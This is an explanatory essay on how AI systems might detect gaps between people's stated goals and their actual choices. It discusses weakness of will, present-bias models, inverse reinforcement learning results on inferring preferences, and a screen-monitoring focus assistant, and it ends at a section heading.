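# Using AI to detect gaps between people's stated goals and their actual choices

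## Stated goals, actual choices and the reasons they differ

People often say they want one thing and then choose another. A student plans to spend Sunday evening studying for an exam, but opens her laptop at seven and watches videos until eleven. A large language model (a system trained on text to produce and interpret language) can now detect this mismatch if it is given the plan she typed that afternoon and a record of her screen that evening. Finding out why the two differ is much harder. The student may have given in to temptation, but she may also have got the exam date wrong, dropped the course or never meant to study, and the screen record could be the same in each case.

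### Three kinds of preference

A stated preference is what a person says she wants or values. The student says she wants to study. A revealed preference is what a person's choices suggest she wants, if choices count as evidence of wants. On Sunday evening, the student chooses to watch videos. A reflective preference is what a person would endorse after calm, informed consideration. Nobody can observe it directly, so an observer has to estimate it from what she says and does, or ask her again when she is rested and has the facts.

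Her stated goal may not be what she would prefer on reflection, since she might conclude that the degree was her parents' idea. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* that choices have no automatic priority over statements as evidence of what people want. For instance, economists have estimated how much people value a longer life from the extra pay in dangerous jobs, but the people who take such jobs are unusual, and people in general are bad at weighing small changes in the risk of death. Someone who considers life priceless may also fail to fasten a seatbelt.

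Philosophers call one kind of mismatch weakness of will, or akrasia, which means acting intentionally against one's own judgement of what is best. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denies that this ever happens. He argues that nobody willingly goes toward what she believes to be bad, so what looks like weakness must be ignorance of the good. Aristotle, in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, thought that this contradicted common experience. He distinguished people who deliberate and then give in from people who act on impulse without deliberating. The contemporary philosopher Richard Holton defines weakness of will differently, as giving up a resolution too readily, whether or not the person thinks the new course is worse.

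If Socrates was right, every lapse is a kind of mistake, and better understanding should cure it. To detect weakness of will on the usual definition, an observer needs to know what the student judged best while she was watching. On Holton's definition, the observer needs the history of her resolution and some idea of what would have been a good enough reason to drop it.

### Five explanations of a gap

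The student's evening could have come about in at least five ways:

- She lost self-control. At eight o'clock she still thought that studying was the better use of the evening, and she went on watching.
- She made a mistake about the facts. She believed that the exam was on Friday when it was on Wednesday, or that one evening would be enough for material that needs three.
- She changed her mind. On Sunday afternoon she decided to drop the course.
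- Her statement was insincere or idealised. She told her mother she would study in order to end a phone call, or she described the student she would like to be.
- Constraints or incentives got in the way. Her library login had expired and she could not open the reading, or someone was paying her to review the videos.

A person who loses self-control or acts on a factual mistake, such as a wrong date, fails by her own standards, because she wishes she had acted differently or would if she knew the facts. Dropping a goal she no longer holds is not a failure. If she makes a promise just to end a phone call and then breaks it, she hasn't shown weak will, though there may be something wrong with the promise. A student who skips the reading because she can't open it may be making the best use she can of her evening.

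Some reasons are hard to place in a single category on the list. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016), a psychology review, describes "second thoughts" at the moment of acting. These can arise because a person failed to foresee how hungry or aroused she would be, or because a tempting alternative led her to talk herself into an indulgence. This may feel like a change of mind, but whether she still agrees with it the next morning seems a better guide to whether it was one than how it felt at the time. Forgetting is also hard to classify, though it is probably closest to a factual mistake, since a reminder fixes it. In one experiment the review cites, 8% of young, healthy participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24% forgot when their attention was divided.

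There is less evidence on insincere statements. Sheeran and Webb report that intentions based on social pressure predict behaviour less well than intentions based on a person's own beliefs about the outcome. They also report that people become less likely to act on an intention that serves their self-image once others notice it, apparently because the recognition already gives them the identity they wanted. Both findings are consistent with the idea that some stated goals are partly for show, but neither is a measure of insincerity.

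The evidence on constraints is firmer. *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) reviews studies in which intentions predicted health behaviour less well among people living in deprived circumstances. One likely reason is that the same goal is harder to reach with less time, money and opportunity. An observer who attributed that gap to weak will would be blaming people for being poor. Incentives can also separate goals from choices, most visibly inside organisations, where some people may announce a goal that others are paid to ignore.

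The right response depends on which explanation is true. A program that blocks video sites could help the student who lost control, but would only annoy the one who has dropped the course. Paternalism is interfering with a person's choice for that person's own good, and a blocker that someone else imposes on the student is a minor example. Manipulation is influencing a person by bypassing or exploiting her judgement instead of informing it. Telling the student that the exam is on Wednesday informs her judgement, but inventing a rumour that half the class failed last year is manipulation, even if it gets her to do what she had planned.

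### How large the gap is

Psychologists use the term "intention–behaviour gap" for the difference between what people plan to do and what they do. They have measured it in three main ways, which give rather different impressions of its size.

The oldest method is to ask people what they intend, record what they later do and correlate the two. Sheeran and Webb cite an average correlation of 0.53 over 422 studies. Conner and Norman, drawing on later meta-analyses (which pool the results of many studies), put it at 0.42 over 465 studies. For exercise alone, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 109 samples and 47,548 people. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences in behaviour that is associated with differences in intention, so 0.42 corresponds to about 18%. Even that somewhat overstates how much intentions matter,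 because people who intend to exercise tend to exercise already. In the 239 studies that took past behaviour into account, the figure fell to 0.22.

Correlations cannot show that intentions cause behaviour, so researchers randomly assign some people to a programme that strengthens their intentions and compare their behaviour with everyone else's. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 such experiments. The programmes raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and changed behaviour by 0.36, a little over half as much. Two later meta-analyses that Conner and Norman summarise also found a smaller effect on behaviour than on intentions. Rhodes and Dickau pooled 11 experiments on physical activity and found effects of 0.45 on intentions and 0.15 on behaviour. McDermott and colleagues pooled 25 experiments on activity and healthy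 eating and found effects of 0.64 and 0.41.

The effect of intention alone may be smaller than the 0.36 that Webb and Sheeran reported in 2006. They also looked at 15 studies that had barely changed intentions, by 0.07, and behaviour in those still changed by 0.20. So part of the 0.36 probably came from something else, such as greater confidence.

The third method counts the people who intended to act and finds the percentage who did not. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025) describe this as the usual calculation in *Beyond the cross‐section*, and for physical activity they report 46%, from a meta-analysis by Rhodes and de Bruijn. In *From Intention to Enactment*, which followed Chinese undergraduates over three waves of questionnaires, more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly did not later report doing so. The students reported their own exercise, which may well make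 the gap look smaller than it was.

Between a third and a half of people who intend to act fall short, at least for exercise. This base rate is useful, but it does not show how many of them lost self-control. The same 46% can include people who sprained an ankle, took up another hobby or told the researcher what they thought they ought to say. The best clue to how common each reason is comes from how steady the intentions were. In a study by Conner and Godin that Conner and Norman cite, intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady over time and at 0.27 among people whose intentions changed. Changes of mind therefore seem to explain a large part of the gap, though repeated temptation can also make an intention unsteady.

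Some of the measured gap is an artefact of how researchers measure it. They often ask about a vague intention ("exercise regularly over the next six months") and then measure something narrow, such as minutes of vigorous activity last week. Jekauc and colleagues argue that this mismatch makes intentions look weaker than they are. They also warn against applying group figures to individuals. One person may exercise every week out of habit, with little intention to do so, while another may strongly intend to exercise but have no childcare. A system that monitors one student therefore cannot infer her situation from the group average.

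### Present bias

Economists have a precise model of one kind of self-control failure, called present bias. People with present bias give extra weight to whatever is available now, so they reverse their earlier plans when the moment comes. O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, illustrate it with a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suggest that virtually everyone would pick the seven hours if asked in February, but that most people would put the work off on the morning of 1 April.

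The standard formula gives the value that a person places, at time t, on a stream of present and future pleasures u:

Uₜ = uₜ + β(δuₜ₊₁ + δ²uₜ₊₂ + δ³uₜ₊₃ + …)

Here δ (delta) represents ordinary impatience, which shrinks the value of a reward a little more for each period of delay. The parameter β (beta) represents the bias, which shrinks the weight of everything in the future by the same factor, however far off it is. Both lie between 0 and 1. When β is 1, the formula becomes ordinary discounting, and the passage of time alone never makes a person reverse a plan.

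Suppose the student can have 6 units of pleasure on Sunday or 10 on Monday, with β at 0.5 and δ at 1. On Saturday both rewards are in the future, so she halves their values to 3 and 5 and plans to wait. On Sunday the smaller reward is immediate and keeps its full value of 6, while the larger one is still a day away and counts for 5. She drops the plan and takes the smaller reward, even though neither reward has changed and she has learned nothing new.

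With δ at 1, this kind of reversal happens when the smaller reward is worth less than the larger one but more than β times the larger one, which in the example means between 5 and 10. Real biases seem to be milder on average. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies and estimated β at 0.938 for money and 0.750 for other rewards. A student with β at 0.75 would value Monday's reward at 7.5 on Sunday evening and stick to her plan. The videos would have to be worth more than 7.5 to tempt her. For money, the range is narrower, from 9.38 to 10. So present bias of average strength mainly overturns plans when the two options are fairly close in value, and a large, repeated gap needs either an unusually strong bias or another explanation.

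In *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets*, Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019) examined 220 estimates of present bias from 28 articles. People were present-biased on average, but the estimates varied substantially between studies, and there were signs that researchers had modestly over-reported the bias.

The formula also leaves out the student's judgement about what she ought to do, which matters to philosophers. On Sunday evening she prefers the videos, 6 to 5, but she may or may not also judge that she ought to be studying. The model describes a preference that flips on a predictable schedule, which is compatible with weakness of will but isn't the same thing. Someone then has to decide whether her Saturday or her Sunday preference should count. O'Donoghue and Rabin admit that comparing welfare is awkward when a person disagrees with herself over time. They favour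 the "long-run perspective", meaning what she would want for her future behaviour if she were fully informed. This is close to a reflective preference, but favouring it is a value judgement rather than a finding from the data on her choices.

People differ in whether they foresee the reversal. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person sophisticated if she foresees her own bias and naive if she does not. A naive student who says on Saturday that she will study is sincere but wrong about what she will do, so her failure to study is partly lost self-control and partly a mistaken forecast. A sophisticated student may want a commitment device, a restriction she places on her later choices, such as a blocker she cannot switch off before midnight.

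### The four steps of detection

To detect a gap between someone's stated goal and their choices, a person or a piece of software has to establish the goal, interpret the behaviour, compare the two and explain the difference.

Establishing a person's goal is often difficult. Goals go out of date quickly. In one study that Jekauc and colleagues cite, day-to-day changes within the same person accounted for 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active. A system without a recent statement of someone's goals might guess from what people in general want. Abdel Haq and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a sample of Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer. They estimate that the model picked the majority's choice in roughly 86 to 92% of pairs. But they say their evidence cannot show whether a model can recover a specific individual's preferences,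 which a detector would need to do.

Recorded behaviour needs interpretation. Many systems record engagement, meaning measured activity such as clicks, replies and viewing time. Four hours of video could be recorded lectures, for example.

The comparison is fair only if the goal and the behaviour match in target, action, context and time, a standard that Jekauc and colleagues take from earlier work on attitudes. They suggest asking people each day from Monday whether they intend to go to Friday's fitness class, then checking who attends. Similarly, "I will study from seven to nine tonight" is specific enough to compare with what someone did on one Sunday evening, but "I want to do well this year" is too loose.

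The record of the evening helps least in explaining the gap, because choices alone often fit several explanations equally well, even for a simulated agent whose every move is recorded. Other evidence can narrow down the explanations. A wrong date in the student's calendar points to a mistake, a withdrawal form to a change of mind, and an expired login to a constraint. If she installs a blocker on Monday morning, that is fairly good evidence that she saw Sunday as a loss of control. If she doesn't, we can conclude much less, because a student who had the same bias but was unaware of it would see no need for a blocker.

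## What choices alone reveal about a simulated agent that gives in to temptation

Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is easy to specify for chess, where a win can be 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, but nobody knows how to specify it for most of what people do. The inverse method therefore starts from a record of behaviour and searches for the reward function that best explains it.

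Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace the method to a paper that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published in 2000. They show that economists who study choices over time had independently arrived at similar mathematics, and that both fields struggle because many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

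The inference needs an assumption that links reward to behaviour. Researchers usually assume noisy rationality, meaning that the agent tends to pick the better option but makes random errors, with large errors rarer than small ones. The probability of choosing an action a is proportional to exp(α·U(a)), where U(a) is the action's value and α (alpha) is the agent's reliability. At α = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as α grows it almost always chooses the best option. The choices determine only the product of α and the difference in value between options. For example, if an agent picks a café over a doughnut shop three times out of four, the café is worth about 1.1 units more if α is 1, but about 0.55 units more if α is 2.

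Temptation breaks the assumption that errors are random because it pushes choices in the same direction every time. Suppose someone smokes every day but wishes she could quit. An observer who makes this assumption can't explain thousands of cigarettes as random errors, so he will conclude that she values smoking. He may also predict her next cigarette very well, which makes his mistake hard to notice.

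### The restaurant example

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built temptation into the model. Their simulated agents walk around a small grid that contains a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a doughnut shop. One agent, Alice, sets off on the shortest route to the café but ends up at a doughnut shop along the way. Her path makes little sense if she wanted the café, because she never reached it, or if she wanted a doughnut, because the other branch was closer to where she started. Beth, who has similar preferences, takes a longer route that avoids the doughnut shop and eats at the café.

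Alice is naive about her present bias, and Beth is sophisticated about hers. Both discount hyperbolically, which means that a reward worth U that is d steps away counts for only U/(1 + kd), where k is the strength of the bias. The weight falls steeply over the first few steps and slowly after that, so an agent that gets close to a doughnut can come to prefer it to a better meal further on.

In an invented example with k set to 1, a meal at the café is worth 10 and a doughnut 6. At the start, Alice is 10 steps from the café and 7 from the closer doughnut branch. The café's discounted value is 10/11, or 0.91, and the doughnut's is 6/8, or 0.75, so she heads for the café. Later she is 3 steps from the café and 1 step from the doughnut shop on her route. The café's value is then 10/4, or 2.5, and the doughnut's is 6/2, or 3, so she goes in for a doughnut.

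Beth foresees this and rules out the short route. She compares the closer doughnut branch, at 0.75, with a 12-step detour to the café, at 10/13 (about 0.77), and takes the detour because it scores slightly higher.

An observer can infer Alice's preferences by working backwards from her choices. If the doughnut is worth 6 to her, she would have set out for the café only if the café was worth more than 8.25, and she would not have given in if it was worth more than 12. The café is therefore worth between 8.25 and 12 to her, provided that she is naive and k is 1.

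A real observer does not know either of those things. Evans and his colleagues therefore considered many possible agents that differed in their preferences, beliefs, discount rates, noise and foresight. They gave every value within a range the same starting probability, then used Bayes' rule to reweight each candidate by how well it predicted the observed path. Two explanations of Alice's path did well. Either she is naive and likes the café somewhat more than the doughnut, or her choices are very noisy.

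The researchers then gave the model three outings by the same agent, who ate doughnuts twice and once took Beth's detour to the café. Although the agent chose doughnuts more often, the model put the probability that the agent prefers the café at 59%. That figure rose when the researchers lowered the prior probability of heavy noise in the agent's choices. A model without temptation concluded that the agent preferred doughnuts and had to treat the detour as a random error.

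When 50 people judged the same three outings, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues present this as agreement with the model, and it does suggest that many people look beyond the count of visits. But the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so opinion may have been evenly split, and the model itself gave only a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café.

The other two experiments show how much background matters. In one, 120 people knew that the agent had accurate information and had seen it go to the café twice before. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. In the other, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations and were more likely to mention a false belief or a simple preference. For example, Alice might not have known about the closer branch, or might have preferred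 the doughnuts at the second one. Beth might have been walking to the noodle shop and found it closed. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation produces the observed paths only when the values fall in a narrow range, as the gap between 8.25 and 12 illustrates.

Even in a toy world where every step was recorded, temptation became the leading explanation only once the observers had separate evidence of what the agent wanted. Evans and his colleagues also recognise that using other people's opinions as the benchmark is a weakness, and they list finding an alternative as a priority.

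### What one more choice adds

A choice is evidence between two explanations only if they predicted it with different probabilities. Suppose an observer is considering two hypotheses about a man who buys a doughnut. One is that he was tempted and would rather have abstained. The other is that he simply prefers doughnuts. The observer gives each a probability of 50%, and each predicts the purchase with probability 0.9. After the purchase, the probability that he was tempted is

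(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.5

The purchase doesn't help the observer tell the two hypotheses apart, and a hundred more wouldn't either. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post, makes the same point about physics, where no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This hardly matters to physicists, who can use either theory to predict, but it matters a great deal to anyone who wants to help the man, because one hypothesis is a reason to keep doughnuts away from him and the other is a reason to bring him one.

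Now suppose that somebody offers the man an advance restriction, such as a card that the shop will refuse tomorrow. If he is tempted, he accepts with probability 0.8. If he simply prefers doughnuts, he accepts with probability 0.1. When he accepts, the probability that he was tempted becomes

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.40 / 0.45 ≈ 0.89

If he refuses the restriction, the probability that he is tempted, rather than a doughnut lover, falls to about 18%. That is probably too low, because a tempted man who doesn't foresee the problem would refuse too. Suppose that only half of tempted people foresee it and that the rest accept as rarely as doughnut lovers do. Acceptance then raises the probability to 82%, while refusal lowers it only to 38%. These figures are invented, and a detector for real people would need data on how often they ask for such restrictions.

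### Why simplicity does not separate goals from biases

The calculation above compared two sensible hypotheses. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked what happens when an observer considers every possible combination of goal and bias. They split an agent into a reward function, which is what it wants, and a planner, which turns that want into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and errors. A planner and reward function are compatible with the evidence if together they produce the observed behaviour.

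Any reward function fits the agent's choices, because for any goal there is a planner that ignores the goal and produces exactly what the agent did. Armstrong and Mindermann call their proof of this trivial, but the result means that whatever a helper does, the agent might have a goal for which the loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce an explanation. Some very short ones turn out to be absurd. Applied to Alice, they would be:

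- She wants nothing, and this is just how she moves.
- At every step, she wants to take exactly the step she takes, and she is perfectly rational.
- At every step, she wants to avoid exactly the step she takes, and she always does the worst thing by her own standards.

Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour. The absurd explanations contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a human being needs more. For example, people will pay more for a product after seeing an irrelevant high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account has to specify its strength for each product. Judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures, and sometimes within the same person from one conversation to the next. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a sensible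 account contains information that is not in the behaviour, which makes it longer than the absurd ones.

Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to separate a goal from its exact opposite. Suppose one explanation is that Alice likes the café and plans badly. If we reverse everything she wants, and also reverse the planner so that it seeks out what she does not want, the two reversals cancel out and the behaviour is the same. The reversed program is only a couple of minus signs longer.

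The argument assumes that the observer already knows the environment and what the agent would do in every situation, so more watching cannot help. The mathematics covers a finite set of situations and actions, and assumes a "reasonable" programming language, in which steps like reversing a sign take little code. Somebody could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is one character long, and no agreed definition rules such languages out. The results about absurd explanations and reversed goals follow from these assumptions, but the claim that the sensible explanation is longer is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with argument and examples. The conjecture is plausible for human beings but less so for the simulated Alice, because a short program generates her behaviour and the true explanation may be about as short as the absurd ones.

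Armstrong and Mindermann link the result to David Hume's argument that statements about what ought to be don't follow from statements about what is. They do not conclude that people's goals are unknowable. People constantly judge each other's goals and lapses and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and say that observation alone cannot supply them.

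In the doughnut example, accepting the restriction pointed to temptation only because the calculation was based on the assumption that tempted people accept restrictions far more often than doughnut lovers do. A man who wants nothing and happens to take every card he is offered would fit the record just as well.

### When the observer already knows the bias

Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that an observer who knows exactly how an agent discounts the future may still be unable to infer the agent's goals from its choices. Under exponential discounting, a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each step of delay. Skalse and Abate note that this is the only kind of discounting under which plans never reverse merely because time has passed.

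Their example is a gym membership. Buying it gives the agent a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, and the later benefits give 30. The agent can go home at any point before exercising, for a reward of 0. It divides immediate rewards by 1, rewards one step away by 2, and rewards two steps away by 3. At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better.

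Skalse and Abate distinguish three ways an agent might respond. A resolute agent sticks to the original plan and exercises. A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home. A sophisticated agent foresees this and never buys the membership.

A second naive agent could have different rewards and still be indistinguishable from the first by its choices. Suppose it enjoys buying the membership (+1), mildly dislikes exercise (−1), and gets no benefit from exercise afterwards. Like the first agent, it values buying 1 more than going home when it makes that choice, and later values exercising 1 less than going home. Under noisy rationality, only these differences affect behaviour, so the two agents choose each action with the same probability, however long anyone watches. Yet if all rewards counted equally, the first agent would do best by exercising, for a total of 13, and the second by buying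 the membership and never using it. A helper who pushed both agents to exercise would make the second worse off.

Skalse and Abate prove that this problem arises in nearly every environment where actions make a difference. For each reward function, there is another that produces the same behaviour but implies a different best course of action for an agent that discounts exponentially. The exception is when the simulated agent discounts the next step at exactly the same rate as the exponential one. The proof assumes that the observer knows the environment, the discounting and the amount of noise, and has unlimited data. It also assumes that the number of situations is finite and that every episode ends after a limited number of steps. Observers with less knowledge would presumably do worse.

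The theorem applies only to a single fixed environment, though, and adding a new choice can distinguish agents that the original choices could not. If the gym also sold a membership that forces the buyer to exercise, the first agent would be indifferent between the two memberships, since it is naive and expects to exercise anyway. The second would value the binding membership at only 0.5, against 1 for the ordinary one, and would tend to avoid it. The theorem also doesn't show that the rival reward function is plausible. Someone who knows that exercise usually improves people's health has good reason to doubt that the second agent is a typical gym member, but that knowledge doesn't come from observing members' choices.

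### Assuming what counts as an error

One reply to both results is to state openly which departures from rationality the observer will count as errors. The restaurant model already does this by treating the undiscounted value of the café as what Alice really wants and her impatience as a bias, though someone else could say that wanting things soon is part of what she wants. Economists make the same value judgement when they favour a person's long-run preferences.

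Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an observer's assumption about how people make choices has large effects on how well it can infer their goals. They simulated people with eight kinds of bias, including short-sightedness, over-optimism and hyperbolic discounting, and tried to recover each simulated person's goals from their behaviour. They used simulations because nobody has an independent record of a real person's reward function to check the answer against. An observer that wrongly treated a biased person as noisily rational could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

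However, an observer who models a bias correctly can learn more from a biased agent than from a perfectly rational one. In small random environments, seven of the eight biases, each set at its most informative strength, allowed better inferences than fully rational behaviour. A driving simulation shows why. A driver who plans far ahead merges into the same gap whether she cares a lot about speed or only a little. A short-sighted driver pulls out to overtake only if she cares a lot about speed. The observer therefore learned about half of what there was to learn about the drivers' goals from the short-sighted ones, and almost nothing from the far-sighted ones.

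The same effect appears in the restaurant numbers. A patient agent who walked straight to the café would reveal only that she liked it more than a doughnut, while Alice's lapse also puts an upper limit on how much more Alice likes the café.

In many of the simulations, an observer who knew the type of bias but not its exact strength still did better than one who assumed noisy rationality. Even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none. This is encouraging for detecting temptation, but Chan and colleagues always knew which bias they had put in, whereas the type of bias in real people is disputed.

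Other researchers have replaced noisy rationality with different assumptions. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) is about inferring biases in what people attend to. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) assumed that people look only a limited distance ahead, which varies with the situation. They applied this to data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 people overtaking on a simulated motorway, the latter from an earlier study by Lee and colleagues. Their method predicted the next action correctly 64.7% of the time in the street task and 71.8% on the motorway, compared with 54.9% and 62.9% for a standard method.

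The method predicted better because it had a better account of how people plan, which does not show that it found their real goals. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that many combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour, and the reward they inferred was consistent with the one from the standard method. Two measures of how far ahead people looked correlated with their self-reported anxiety and tendency to act without thinking, which gives the account of planning some outside support.

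Confidently assuming that people make errors also raises an ethical problem. If a machine is sure what someone wants and sure that she will fail to get it, then serving her preferences seems to require making the decision for her. Armstrong and Mindermann point this out and admit that their framework does not yet account for self-determination. Under their test for manipulation, a system overrides a person's preferences when it puts her in a situation where her own behaviour serves her goals badly. An advertiser who manipulates people into buying a product and then concludes from the sales that they love it would fail this test. But the test relies on the person's true goals, so it is only as reliable as the assumptions used to infer them.

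### Learning the bias from other data

Another reply is to measure the bias somewhere else. If we pay Alice to reach the café in an experiment, we know her goal, and any detour into the doughnut shop is evidence about her planning. An observer could then use the measured bias to interpret her ordinary walks.

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) explored whether a system could learn biases from data. According to Chan and colleagues, this had very limited benefit over assuming noisy rationality, which Shah's team attributed to learned planners being more brittle than exact ones. Learning a bias also requires assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an attempt that assumed people were close to noisily rational and trained the planner on labelled examples. In Alice's case, the observer would have to assume that she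 resists doughnuts on an ordinary walk about as well as she does when someone is paying her, which may be false because payment changes the incentives.

An agent's internal workings are another source of data. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who stays in against a confident opponent. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing and have decided from his confidence that his hand is even better. She makes the same move in both cases. If she were a program, a programmer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from her opponent's manner. The programmer would still have to trust that a variable labelled "chance of winning" represented that chance, and human brains have no such labels.

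### Agents who are still learning

Most of this work assumes that the agent already knows what it likes. Someone trying out film genres does not, and her early choices may be poor guides to her taste even though she has no bias and feels no temptation. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) works out what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences while she is still learning them. The observer sees only her choices, not how much she enjoyed each film.

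What an observer can infer from the agent's choices depends on how she learns. The first case is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall compared with always making the best choice shrinks towards zero. The observer can find out which option is best for her by predicting that she likes whatever she chose last. The total error from this method is at most slightly larger than her own. But the observer generally can't find out anything about the rest of her preferences. If she watches nothing but thrillers, she may dislike every other genre or like them all equally, and the observer has no way to tell which.

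An observer can infer more about a learner who is noisily rational and whose estimates of her own taste become more accurate over time. She keeps watching some films from her less favoured genres, and how often she does so shows roughly how much she likes them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an observer who knows how noisy her choices are can recover the strength of her preferences from these frequencies, provided she has tried every option. The observer's average error shrinks under favourable conditions. They conjecture, but have not proved, that an observer could also learn to match the probabilities of her choices.

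These results are theorems without supporting experiments, and they do not cover Alice. Both kinds of learner end up choosing roughly in line with their real preferences, whereas Alice can pass the doughnut shop every day for a year and go in every time. Still, the results add an explanation that a detector of temptation has to account for. Someone who buys doughnuts for a month and then goes to the café for a month may have overcome a temptation, or she may just never have tried the café before.

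### Using what people say

What people say they want is also behaviour, so an observer who asks them still needs an assumption about how their answers relate to their goals. In the blog post *Using lying to detect human values*, Armstrong suggests training an AI system to recognise when people are lying about facts, then applying it to what they say about their values. This would work if lying about values looks like lying about facts, which he explicitly presents as a normative assumption.

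One commenter objected that people who claim values they plainly lack usually believe what they say. They think they are kind or love animals, and overlook the times they behaved otherwise. A perfect lie detector could catch a student who tells her mother she will study just to end a phone call, but not one who believes her own idealised description of herself.

Suppose the man with the doughnut is equally likely to have been tempted or to simply prefer doughnuts, and he says he wishes he hadn't bought it. If he was tempted, there is a 90% chance he says this. If he simply prefers doughnuts, he may still say it to sound health-conscious, with a 60% chance. By Bayes' rule, his statement raises the probability of temptation from 50% to only 60%. If doughnut lovers said this just 10% of the time, the probability would rise to 90%. How much we learn from asking depends on how often people claim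 regret they don't feel, which varies with who is listening and what the speaker stands to gain.

The wording of the question also matters. Another commenter pointed out that a listener learns very little from "I value animals", but learns what the speaker would give up from "I value animals more than economic growth". *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) applies a similar idea to demonstrations. A robot works out which features of a task a person seemed to overlook when she first demonstrated it, then asks her for a new demonstration with those features in mind. It treats the new demonstration as reliable evidence about those features and the old one as weak evidence. The researchers set the size of that difference using simulated human feedback, so how much more to trust a considered answer than a habit still has to be measured in people.

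## An assistant that compares the screen with a declared intention

The easiest way to find out what someone wants to do in the next hour is to ask them beforehand. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents the Intent Assistant, a Mac program that asks users for their intention and then monitors their screen.

The design drew on interviews with 11 heavy computer users, seven of whom were unhappy with the blockers or time trackers they had tried. Blockers apply the same rule to everything on a site, whether it is a lecture or a cat video, so one user had to switch off a blocker to study English on YouTube, then got distracted and wasted more time.

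### How the assistant works

If the student from the opening example types "study", the assistant asks up to two short questions, such as which subject she means and what materials she will use. A language model then lists ten activities that fit her answers, and the list stays in its instructions for the whole session.

Every two seconds the program takes a screenshot and notes the name of the front application and any web address. The language model (Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash) compares these with her intention, writes a brief rationale and gives a distraction score from 0, for a perfect match, to 1, for no connection, in steps of 0.2. A score below 0.5 counts as on-task and anything else as off-task. The instructions reserve 0.6 for screens whose purpose is unclear, such as a browser's start page, so the program treats these as distractions.

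If she is off task for four seconds, the program shows a small, polite prompt to go back to studying. The prompt reappears every 30 seconds until she does, and then she gets a word of praise. She can mark any message as right or wrong and add a reason. If she marks one wrong, the model looks for an unstated purpose that would make her activity part of the task and writes a rule for similar cases, such as giving lower scores to search results for lectures. The program keeps these rules for up to a day.

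### What a declared goal settles

An observer who sees only someone's choices has to work out both what she wants and how she goes wrong, and many combinations of the two could explain the same choices. The Intent Assistant takes the sentence she typed as the goal and estimates only whether the screen serves it, which a stranger looking over her shoulder could usually judge. The sentence is also recent and covers a single session, so comparing the screen with it is much fairer than comparing it with a resolution she made in January.

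*What Are You Really Trying to Do?* (2026) describes a more ambitious system that infers people's life goals from screenshots of their everyday computer use. Its instructions warn the model that the content on the screen may not be what the user is actively doing or what she believes. The Intent Assistant can't be sure what the user is doing either, but it doesn't have to guess her goal because she has stated it.

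It still relies on the value judgement that what the student typed at seven o'clock should count for more than what she feels like doing at eight. This is easier to defend than most such judgements, because she chose the goal herself and can press Stop whenever she likes. But the program doesn't distinguish between the five explanations of a gap, so she gets the same nudge whether she has lost self-control, misread the timetable or changed her mind.

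### How well it detects distraction

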